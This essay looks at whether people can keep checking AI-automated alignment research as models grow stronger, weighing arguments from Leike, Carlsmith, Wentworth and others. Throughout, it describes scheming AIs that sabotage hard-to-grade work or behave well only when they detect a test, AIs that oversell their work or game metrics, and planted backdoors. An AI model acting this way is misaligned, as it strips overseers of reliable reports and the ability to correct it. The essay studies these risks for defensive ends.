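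Shah's distinction is right, and it shows that Wentworth's examples don't count against delegation in general. A buyer with a mediocre refrigerator is still far better off than a buyer without one. But Wentworth has an answer for the case of AI. If a system has even one property that is both necessary for human survival and hard to check, then people can't safely leave the alignment of that system to someone else. It doesn't help that most of its other properties are easy to check. Wentworth suggests three candidates:

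- whether the system deceives people strategically
- whether it builds another AI
- whether its idea of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations in the same way as ours

In the simple model, L is the loss from an undetected error. The refrigerator has a small L, so it is enough for checking to be easier than producing. If L includes human extinction, the checking has to be good in absolute terms. The crux is then whether partial checks can together be good enough. A commenter who disagreed with Wentworth thought they might, because researchers can detect some simple forms of deception and use what they learn to look for complicated ones. Wentworth's supporters replied that a sufficiently powerful system needs only one form of deception that gets past the checks.

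The post is weak evidence about how often buyers get a bad deal. It rests mostly on Wentworth's own impressions, and one commenter had the opposite experience, finding mostly clever features when learning more about popular products. Wentworth accepts that the claim is testable but thinks testing it would take a lot of work, since it would require detailed research into many products.

Yudkowsky sees the problem starting earlier, when the AI learns to do research. In an online exchange about handing over alignment research, he asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could produce an AI that they can justifiably trust to give good ones. Machine learning can train an AI to give right answers if a reliable judge rewards them. If the judge is unreliable, training instead rewards the AI for finding whatever the judge mistakenly approves of.

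To illustrate this, Yudkowsky imagined that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to say whether its view that human-level AI would arrive around 2050 was groundless. The foundation could train the AI only on its own writing and judgements. Whenever it held an essay contest for criticism of its views, its judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than the foundation thought. Nothing in this training would teach the AI to tell the foundation it was wrong. Yudkowsky added that MIRI would have the same problem.

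The example assumes that the judges are wrong about the thing they want to learn. The argument is weak when they can recognise a good answer once they see it. It is strongest on the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, and they agree that direct training on human feedback isn't enough for those tasks.

### The comparison with human research

If people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, they can't pick out the good human proposals either. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's argument, which seems to rule out human research along with AI research. It is a weaker objection to the five reasons above, which are meant to show that AI research would be worse. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted another difference, which is that people doing their own research can keep to methods they understand, while reviewers may have to assess work that uses methods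 they don't.

Shah, writing in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, compares using AI in alignment research to hiring. Managers want to hire people more competent than themselves, and they already risk hiring someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. Shah accepts that this risk is more severe with AI, but sees it as a familiar kind of problem that developers have to manage.

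Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied with a more worrying version of the comparison. In his version, the new employee comes as ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times faster than anyone else, and some of them work in the hiring department. One bad decision could then affect everyone hired afterwards. Shah answered that human employees also mislead their managers and are better than current AIs at not getting caught. Organisations cope with this imperfectly, and Shah thinks developers could do much better with AI because they have far more ways to shape and control it.

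That is a good answer to the worry about misleading work, since a developer can test an AI far more thoroughly than a company could test an employee. It is a weaker answer to the problem of correlation, because ten thousand copies of one agent lack the variety of backgrounds and blind spots that ten thousand employees have.

Other readers think reviewers will adjust by giving all AI-made research less weight, because they will know some of it is bad even if they can't tell which. Millions of AI-written papers might then change reviewers' minds only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, fewer people end up with false confidence, and the main harm is that the research becomes less useful, which would still mean that checking had fallen behind.

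This kind of caution might not be enough, however. In the example of the ten studies, a cautious reader might assume that a schemer passes each study two thirds of the time instead of one third. If the reader still treated the studies as independent, ten passes would bring the estimated chance of scheming down to 0.4%, less than a fifth of the real figure. Twenty would bring it below 0.01%. To avoid this, the reader would have to cap the combined weight of the studies, however many there are.

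### Small steps

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge the hope that each step from one agent to the next will be small enough for the current agent to handle. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, a defender of delegation described an extreme version in which no checker has to judge a system much more capable than itself. An AI that can do three months of an expert's work builds and checks one that can do six months, which builds and checks one that can do a year, and so on.

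Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, with the first group supposedly in charge of the whole government. The defender replied that each generation only has to be trustworthy enough to make the next one trustworthy, so the bottom of the chain doesn't have to control the rest. People would then have to solve the problem only once, by making sure the first capable AI isn't pretending to be aligned.

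Shah made a related point in reply to Wentworth. Suppose developers have AIs twice as smart as people and need to align AIs four times as smart. If the first AIs are aligned, their help can only improve the odds. If they aren't, the developers are already in trouble, and doing the research without AI is unlikely to save them. Elsewhere, Shah accepts that a method must at some point transfer from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can, but says this gap is much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model from 2025, and superintelligence.

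Small steps make each check easier, and this is probably the best reply to the claim that tasks get harder to supervise as AIs become more capable. But Shah's argument treats the first AIs as either aligned or not, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents that aren't scheming but still make mistakes. Such agents could assess their successor confidently but wrongly.

The risks also accumulate. If each generation independently had a 2.4% chance of scheming, the chance that at least one of ten generations schemed would be about 22%. If the generations instead shared one false assumption, the total risk could be lower, but a long series of reassuring results would be no evidence that the assumption was true.

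### Research that could help

Bowkis and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. They think agents will have to learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well, and they see two ways to achieve this.

One approach is to train agents on related tasks that are easier to judge. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only how models behave on those tests. And if people can't judge the new tests it designs, they can't tell whether the training carried over.

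The other is scalable oversight, where people judge small parts of a question and combine the answers. Some parts will still need judgement, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the next agent schemes, but this is progress if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider the combining step a bigger obstacle, because existing methods can't satisfactorily combine probabilities that depend on each other, and a safety assessment consists largely of such probabilities.

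They propose experiments on both, using tasks where somebody knows the right answer. Researchers could give non-experts a task that only experts can judge, and measure how much each oversight method helps them. They could also take projects that finished after an agent's training data ends, give the agent the notes and code from partway through, and compare how well it and people continue the work. In a third experiment, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, with AI help, would try to find them.

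To deal with correlated evidence, they suggest testing how well agents predict events that depend on each other. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check properly. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its success would show how much information the studies had kept. This score would not show whether the original conclusions were right, so a mistake repeated throughout the original research could carry over into the new studies.

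## The case that checking keeps ahead

People who expect checking to keep up start from the everyday observation that judging work usually takes much less effort than producing it. If this holds for alignment research, a few researchers can supervise far more work than they could do themselves. If AI also helps with the judging, they may be able to keep doing so as the systems improve.

### Judging and producing

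Leike lists "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for hope in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Football fans can see which team is winning, though very few could play at that level. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. A company spends far less time evaluating its employees than they spend working, and if those evaluations were uninformative, its promotions and dismissals would be random.

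Leike's most relevant example is peer review. A NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it, yet committees that judge the same papers agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, the second committee still rejects 46% of the papers that the first accepts. Reviewers can also agree that a paper should be accepted without having found its errors.

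Leike adds that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to do, every AI developer would have to solve alignment separately, because nobody could recognise someone else's solution.

The principle has exceptions, some of which Leike lists. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is really yours. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label because buyers would need a laboratory to find out. Work by a malicious AI could also be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a hidden flaw in the model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would see nothing wrong with the code. If the reviewer is afraid to run the code, rewriting it from scratch might even be quicker than reviewing it.

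Leike has since been more specific about which research is easy to judge. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) lists areas where researchers already have a score to improve. One is the alignment of released models, which Anthropic measures by having one AI try to provoke bad behaviour and another judge the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect, but the best available. Where research depends on taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, Leike suggests letting AIs try many things and filtering the findings afterwards. In April 2026, though, Leike wrote on X that most alignment research isn't very crisp and that evaluating it takes research taste. Filtering the findings would therefore take taste too, so Leike's suggestion shifts the difficulty to whoever checks them.

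### Problems with quick checks

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In one example, there are 100 switches and a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on". The task is to find a setting of the switches that meets every condition, if one exists. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, and no known method is quick on all such problems. But a single pass through the list shows whether a proposed setting works.

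This problem belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, which would make checking easier than solving in this formal sense.

The analogy has two weaknesses. First, NP contains only problems with quick checks, so the analogy can't show that alignment research is quick to check. Second, the definition guarantees a quick check only when the answer is "yes". If no setting of the switches works, there may be no short way to show it. Similarly, someone can show that a paper contains an error by pointing to the line, but there may be no short way to show that it contains none.

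Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives an informal account that also covers tasks outside NP. Solving a Sudoku takes much longer than checking one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Wei names five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
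- Each check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Wei uses "verifier's law" to mean that the more of these properties a task has, the easier it is to train an AI on it. If this is right, AI will improve fastest at the work that people can check most easily, which suits Leike's plan. The law gives much less reason to expect progress on a task that lacks one of the properties. For example, the 10% rate in the invented paper on deception is easy to compute and compare, but it may not measure deception.

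Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. Suppose a researcher spends 200 hours building a test, after which each result takes 6 minutes to check instead of 10 hours. For 10 results, the test takes more time than it saves. For 1,000 results, it cuts the total from 10,000 hours to 300. A volume of AI research that would overwhelm reviewers reading one paper at a time therefore makes good tests more worthwhile to build. However, a flaw in the test would affect all 1,000 results.

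### The program that halts

In 2022 Wentworth offered a counterexample to the general principle that checking something is easier than producing it. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. If there were such a method, you could write a program that applied it to its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the method's answer was that it would stop. The method would be wrong about that program.

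Several readers replied that this compares two different jobs: producing one program and checking every possible program. In practice, a checker could accept only programs without loops or recursion, which always stop, and send back anything unclear. One reader imagined asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. You would need precise instruments to check a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, but you can just ask for a taller one.

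The checker can also demand evidence. A programmer who knows that a program halts presumably has a reason, and can write it down as a proof. Finding a proof may be hard, but software can check one written in a formal language.

Wentworth answered that asking again doesn't help against a producer looking for work that will fool the checker. He argued that people think papers are easier to review than to write only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reader with the pile of sand replied that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either.

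Wentworth and one reader had their most useful disagreement over software security. An attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere, so finding the flaw may be very hard, but confirming it is usually quick. The reader had looked at results from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once they were pointed out. If so, an AI can search for flaws and a person can confirm what it finds. Wentworth doubted that this experience proves much, because people would rarely notice the cases where confirming a flaw is hard. The reader suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, as it does when someone who claims to have found a security hole proves it by breaking in.

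Wentworth's example does refute the claim that checking is always easier than producing. It doesn't refute Leike's plan, which lets people discard whatever they can't evaluate, but discarding work has a cost. In the simple model, the strong generator's harder work lost 13.75 per output when the checker caught only 20% of errors. Suppose the checker now rejects everything that the agent can't make clear. This stops 95% of wrong results, but also 60% of right ones:

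0.5 × 0.4 × 30 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 60 − 4 = 0.5

The AI is now barely worth using. If the strict checker rejected 70% of correct results, using the AI would again be a net loss.

Wentworth's point about completeness also still holds. As another reader objected, people can confirm and fix every flaw an AI reports without anyone learning that no flaws remain. The claim that a system is safe to deploy is a claim that no flaws remain.

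### AI critics

When a search for flaws finds nothing, that is some evidence that the result is right, and the evidence is stronger if the searcher is better. Suppose half of an agent's results are wrong, and an AI critic finds the flaw in 80% of the wrong ones and never flags a correct one. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the result is wrong falls from 50% to 17%. If a second, equally accurate critic also finds nothing, and its misses are independent of the first critic's, the chance falls to 4%. If the second critic misses exactly the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at 17%.

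An early OpenAI study, which Leike described in 2022, found that people noticed 50% more flaws when given a model's criticisms. The task wasn't hard for people, and the model had no superhuman skill at it. The study also found a surprisingly small gap between the flaws a model could recognise and the flaws it pointed out, but this gap did not shrink as models got larger.

For the plan to work, critics have to improve along with generators. The best recent evidence that they can comes from detecting misuse, which is a different job from checking research. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that prompts Claude, after each response, to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that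 a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It also improves with each new model, because each model assesses its own responses.

These percentages measure agreement with another AI, which may itself be wrong. And a harmful request is probably easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in an experiment.

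A model may also judge its own research poorly for reasons that don't apply when it judges other people's requests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks. A separate critic has less reason to defend the work.

### Debate and smaller questions

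In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each tries to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to read everything. If one AI presents an analysis with 200 steps and the other attacks step 137, where the scoring script drops some of the questions, the judge can look at just those few lines of the script.

Debate works badly when an honest debater knows that a claim is false but can't show where it goes wrong. A standard example is the false claim that a very large number is prime. The obvious way to refute it is to find a factor, which may be extremely hard, but much quicker tests can show that the claim is false without finding one. For instance, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, which proves that 91 isn't prime without identifying its factors, 7 and 13.

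Leike replies that the honest debater can explain the test, and the judge can accept it as evidence. But sometimes an AI may have a reliable hunch that it can't explain. Leike would then discard the work, even if it was right, and have people do the task themselves, which keeps the checking sound but makes the AI less useful.

Decomposition divides a large question into parts small enough for people to judge. In Leike's preferred version, recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a person evaluate a piece of work. People also evaluate each assistant, if necessary with help from further assistants on smaller tasks. A person judging the invented deception paper might ask one assistant to compare the code with the write-up and another to look for questions that involve role-play. The person could then check a sample of each assistant's answers.

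Small errors can add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts and people judge each part correctly 98% of the time, they have a 67% chance of getting all 20 right, assuming their mistakes are independent. Combining the answers is a further difficulty, as described earlier.

Debate and decomposition are both forms of scalable oversight, and their promise on fuzzy questions is still mostly theoretical. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. Leike isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have answers don't benefit much from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason add little. If he's right, those tasks were a poor test of the methods, and the lack of progress is less discouraging. But there is still no demonstration that the methods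 work on hard fuzzy tasks, which is where the case that checking keeps ahead most needs one.

### Running the work again

AI can also make experiments easier to repeat. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. If a worthless method has a 1 in 20 chance of passing because of a lucky random seed, its chance of passing three fresh runs is 1 in 8,000.

Anthropic's agents for weak-to-strong training worked for a total of 800 hours at about $22 an hour, including the cost of training models. At that price, a developer could afford to repeat a lot of work. The agents had found their two best methods on chat tasks, and Anthropic tested these methods on mathematics and coding, which the agents hadn't used. This was a more demanding test than repeating the same experiment. On the project's scale from 0 to 1, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47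 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. A few extra experiments were enough to show that one method was much more general than the other.

Repeating an experiment exposes lucky results, but not a measure that rewards the wrong thing. In the same project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. This trick would have kept scoring well however many times the experiment was rerun, but people caught it because they looked at the method as well as the score.

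Replications by copies of one model may not be very independent either. When Anthropic started all the agents from the same place, they quickly settled on similar ideas, and they made much more progress once each had a different starting point. This result concerns ideas rather than mistakes, but a developer who wants independent checks should probably vary the models, instructions and data as well as the random seeds.

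### Reading a model's internal activity

All the aids so far judge what a model writes or does, but researchers can also look inside it. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information that may never appear in its answer. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a way to turn these numbers into readable text.

The method uses two more copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to preserve as much information as possible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure this as:

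1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Guessing the mean every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee that the description is true, or even readable, so the researchers looked for other evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

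Anthropic then tried the method on a harder problem. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded less than 3% of the time with other tools and 12% to 15% of the time with the new method. That's a large improvement, but most attempts still failed, even though the model was small and people had planted the flaw.

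The method could help most in detecting when a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, which rerunning tests can't reveal. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. They showed such signs 26% of the time on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% of the time in real conversations. You would expect this pattern if the method worked, but nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly to confirm it.

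The descriptions sometimes contain invented details. For example, one wrongly described a text as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". People can check a claim like that against the text, but they can't easily check a claim about the model's reasoning, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool is also too expensive to run on every word of a long transcript. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on internal activity, can be much cheaper. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect cheating on tasks in real time, though they are designed to detect one known kind of misbehaviour and would not describe an unexpected one.

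Developers may soon depend more on such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what models write may therefore catch fewer problems as the models improve.

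In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that can help within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already runs production monitors based on its tools for turning a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

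### Keeping pace without sharing blind spots

For checking to keep ahead, the checker has to improve at least as fast as the generator's errors become subtler. In the simple model, a person's detection rate fell from 70% to 20% with the stronger generator. To bring it back to 70%, AI aids would have to catch 62.5% of the errors that the person misses. If the next generator's errors were so subtle that the person caught only 5% of them, the aids would have to catch 68% of the rest, which is only slightly more, but each of those errors would be harder to find.

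An aid's overall detection rate can be misleading here. If the aid catches 62.5% of all errors, including every error the person would have caught anyway, the combined rate is 62.5%, not 70%.

The checker must also be able to recognise errors that the generator misses. A generator that reviews its work before submitting it will already have removed most of the errors it can recognise. A copy of the same model, with no new tools or information, may find few of those that remain, however capable it is. The most helpful aids will be those that add something the generator lacked, such as a new experiment, a differently trained model or a reading of the generator's internal activity.

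Nobody has shown that either requirement will continue to hold. A reader of Leike's 2026 essay suggested a reason for doubt: people have left many examples that connect technical work to good judgement, such as clear explanations of proofs, but AIs working beyond the limits of human research will have fewer to learn from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

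For Leike's argument to work, these requirements have to hold only until people have an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue it. Until then, researchers would be checking work in their own field at roughly their own level. After that, Leike expects that improving a model could feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

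## The view that it depends on the kind of research

Carlsmith thinks checking can keep up for some kinds of alignment research and may fall behind for others. In his 2025 essay on automating this research, he is fairly optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He is much less sure about what he calls conceptual research, which people can't check by either method. He proposes automating the checkable research first, then using it to find better ways of checking the rest.

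### Experiments, proofs and arguments

Checking is easiest when one number measures success, such as how well a model predicts text. Some alignment research can be checked this way, such as attempts to make a model cheat less often. Most experimental science is less clear-cut, because researchers also have to decide what a result means and what to test next. Carlsmith still thinks people judge such science fairly well, since they can test a doubtful interpretation with another experiment. He counts a lot of alignment research as this kind of science.

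People can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements tend to persist. In alignment, conceptual research includes assessing plans that nobody can test yet, working out how an AI might become dangerous, and defining ideas such as agency.

Whether research counts as conceptual or empirical depends on how people can check it, not how much abstract thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Work can also become checkable later. The first proposals for AI debate, in 2018, were mostly conceptual because researchers couldn't yet test them properly, but they would count as empirical research today.

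If an AI proved that a system never deceives its users, software could check the proof, but not whether its definition of "deceive" captures what people mean by the word. Carlsmith thinks much of the value of today's formal alignment research is supposed to lie in such definitions, and that part remains conceptual.

A commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science needs conceptual insight too. The commenter had found two very different figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers, so someone has to think of an explanation for the difference. The commenter thought one team had measured something other than reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that once someone has such an idea, further experiments can test it. That is a good answer for ideas an AI proposes, but it doesn't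 address the ideas the AI leaves out.

### Judging the work and judging its source

People can evaluate a piece of work directly or evaluate the process that produced it. To decide whether to trust a textbook on string theory, you could try to follow the physics, or look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and points out that most real judgements mix them.

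A check can become less reliable when the system that produced the output improves, even if the output looks the same. For example, a detective might believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

This also explains why a method that works for human research may not work for AI research. Researchers usually have good reason to believe a colleague is trying to do honest work. They have less evidence that an AI is, so they have to examine its output more carefully.

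When people can't judge the output well, they have to rely more on the process that produced it. One way to do this is to study how an AI's behaviour generalises. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on level 3. The other way is to look inside the AI. If researchers could tell that it was really trying to give good answers, they would have some reason to trust answers they couldn't grade.

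A scheming AI could make the evidence about its behaviour unreliable by doing well on levels 1 and 2 and sabotaging level 3. People would then depend mainly on checking its output. Carlsmith would prefer that developers not use such an AI at all, but if they did, he would be more comfortable with them using it for research they can check by experiment or proof. He warns that even there, the good record of sciences like physics is less reassuring, because physicists have rarely had colleagues who were trying to sabotage the field.

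### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith thinks experimental alignment research has some advantages over other sciences. Researchers can read and change the inside of a neural network far more easily than neuroscientists can read and change a brain, and their experiments run at computer speed. Yudkowsky is generally pessimistic about judging alignment research, but he makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because people can see whether the results are good.

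Once AIs can do this experimental work as well as top human experts, Carlsmith would have them run large numbers of experiments on checking itself. He suggests several:

- Keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI help let those people find them.
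- Train an AI only on data from before a certain date, and score its forecasts of what happened next.
- Build a simple simulated civilisation, ask AIs what will happen in it, and run the simulation to find out.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as top alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. This might seem circular, since building a trustworthy AI researcher could itself require conceptual research, but he answers that you don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics.

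He does expect to need such advances later, on the way to a safe superintelligence. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith adds that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. His plan therefore only postpones much of the conceptual work until better help is available.

### How much of the research is checkable

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what share of AI research can be checked, and counting papers would probably overstate it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers a year of papers and forum posts, but its compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write a paper about.

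Some research is also hard to classify. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they chose failures such as deception partly because a benchmark could show whether a fix worked. They name scalable oversight as an example of research that is hard to supervise. This complicates Carlsmith's plan, which depends on automating research into scalable oversight.

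I think both descriptions are partly right. Researchers can clearly score an oversight method on questions with known answers, but they have to use judgement to decide whether it will also work on questions without known answers. Some of the work of building better checks is therefore hard to check too.

The size of the uncheckable share matters a lot. Suppose AI speeds up all the checkable work by the same factor, while people do the rest at their old speed. If u is the uncheckable share of the original working time and f is the factor, the research as a whole speeds up by:

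1 / [u + (1 − u) / f]

| Uncheckable share | Overall speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If 30% of the work can't be checked, making the AI another ten times faster adds very little. Carlsmith's plan would then have to reduce that 30%, by turning conceptual questions into testable ones or finding better ways to judge them.

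### Whether success carries over

The plan also assumes that progress on checkable research will help with conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues have doubts about both routes described earlier, training AIs on easier tasks and splitting up harder ones.

Some people expect that as developers train models on a wider range of tasks with checkable answers, the models' skills will transfer to tasks without them. For example, models already write well, although good writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so developers could train models directly on human feedback. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence that models will do well on tasks that people judge badly.

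Even if the skill did transfer, people couldn't confirm it on tasks they can't judge. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this: a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the AI's performance without measuring it, or a better way to judge those tasks.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned that on physics problems at levels 1 and 2, which people can grade, an AI that had learned only to please its judges would do as well as one that had learned to do good research. The two would perform differently only at level 3, where nobody can grade the answers.

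Researchers could partly test for this by training an AI on the judgements of non-experts and having experts grade the results. If the AI had learned only to impress its judges, the experts should notice. But the test would not show whether an AI exploits the blind spots of experts, which the developer also needs to know.

Carlsmith doubts that splitting up a task can make up for a very large gap in expertise. He doesn't expect a huge team of average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divide up the task and listen to AIs debate it. But his plan only needs experts to evaluate research at about the level of top experts, which should be much easier.

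Bowkis and colleagues are less reassured, because existing methods assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts in alignment research may still disagree about some parts. They also doubt that simpler aids, such as training judges or holding structured discussions among experts, will be enough.

The two routes depend on each other more than they appear to, because researchers may need to split a difficult task into parts to find out whether training on easier tasks worked. If people can't judge the parts either, they would need a theory of generalisation, which nobody has yet. Carlsmith's experiments could make transfer more or less plausible and seem well worth running, but they can't guarantee that transfer will happen.

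### The final judgement

Somebody eventually has to decide whether the next system is safe to use. Carlsmith accepts that this decision is at least partly conceptual, because it means combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He notes that the same is true in nuclear energy and aerospace, where engineers manage to make such judgements.

Carlsmith also rejects the argument that experiments are inadequate simply because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it could. People often make good predictions about situations they haven't observed. For example, you can be confident before you hand Bob a butcher's knife that he won't stab you with it. That prediction is less reliable if Bob has been behaving nicely to get the knife, and Carlsmith agrees that AIs subverting their tests is a crucial problem.

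If a developer checked its safety assessments against its record, ten successes in a row would be only weak evidence that it had the risk right, even if people could always recognise a scheming model. Suppose it gives each new generation of AI a 2% chance of scheming. The chance of ten safe generations in a row is 82% if that estimate is right, and still 35% if the real risk is 10% each time.

The developer could build a longer record by predicting things it can soon observe, such as how often a new model will cheat on a set of coding tasks. Hundreds of such predictions would show whether its forecasts are calibrated for ordinary behaviour, but not for scheming.

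Better methods of combining evidence could also help. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which map how uncertain claims depend on each other. Once someone has drawn the map and supplied the probabilities, a computer can do the remaining calculations, but a person still has to judge what belongs on the map. So experiments and formal methods can support much of a safety assessment, but I don't see how they could replace that judgement.

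### If capabilities research speeds up more

Another commenter on the essay argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because it eventually gets objective feedback, such as the revenue an AI earns, while people have to evaluate alignment with their own fallible judgement. If so, automation would speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

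Lermen (2026) makes the same argument in more detail in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. A model can't fake the ability to do well on such a test, but it can behave better when it recognises a test of alignment. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it used probes and found signs that the model recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen adds that alignment researchers have to answer conceptual questions that don't come up in capabilities research, including what it means for a system to be aligned.

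Models do cheat on coding tests, so capabilities scores can mislead as well. But users eventually notice when software doesn't work. One commenter imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising to reward it if it made a billion dollars and a year of checks afterward found no wrongdoing. The owner wouldn't need to know how to judge a business plan. Waiting doesn't help, though, against an AI that behaves well until it can take over.

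As the table above shows, if 5% of capabilities research and 30% of alignment research were uncheckable, and AI did the rest 10 times faster, capabilities research would speed up 6.9 times and alignment research 2.7 times. If AI did the rest 100 times faster, the figures would be 16.8 and 3.3, so the gap would widen as AI got faster.

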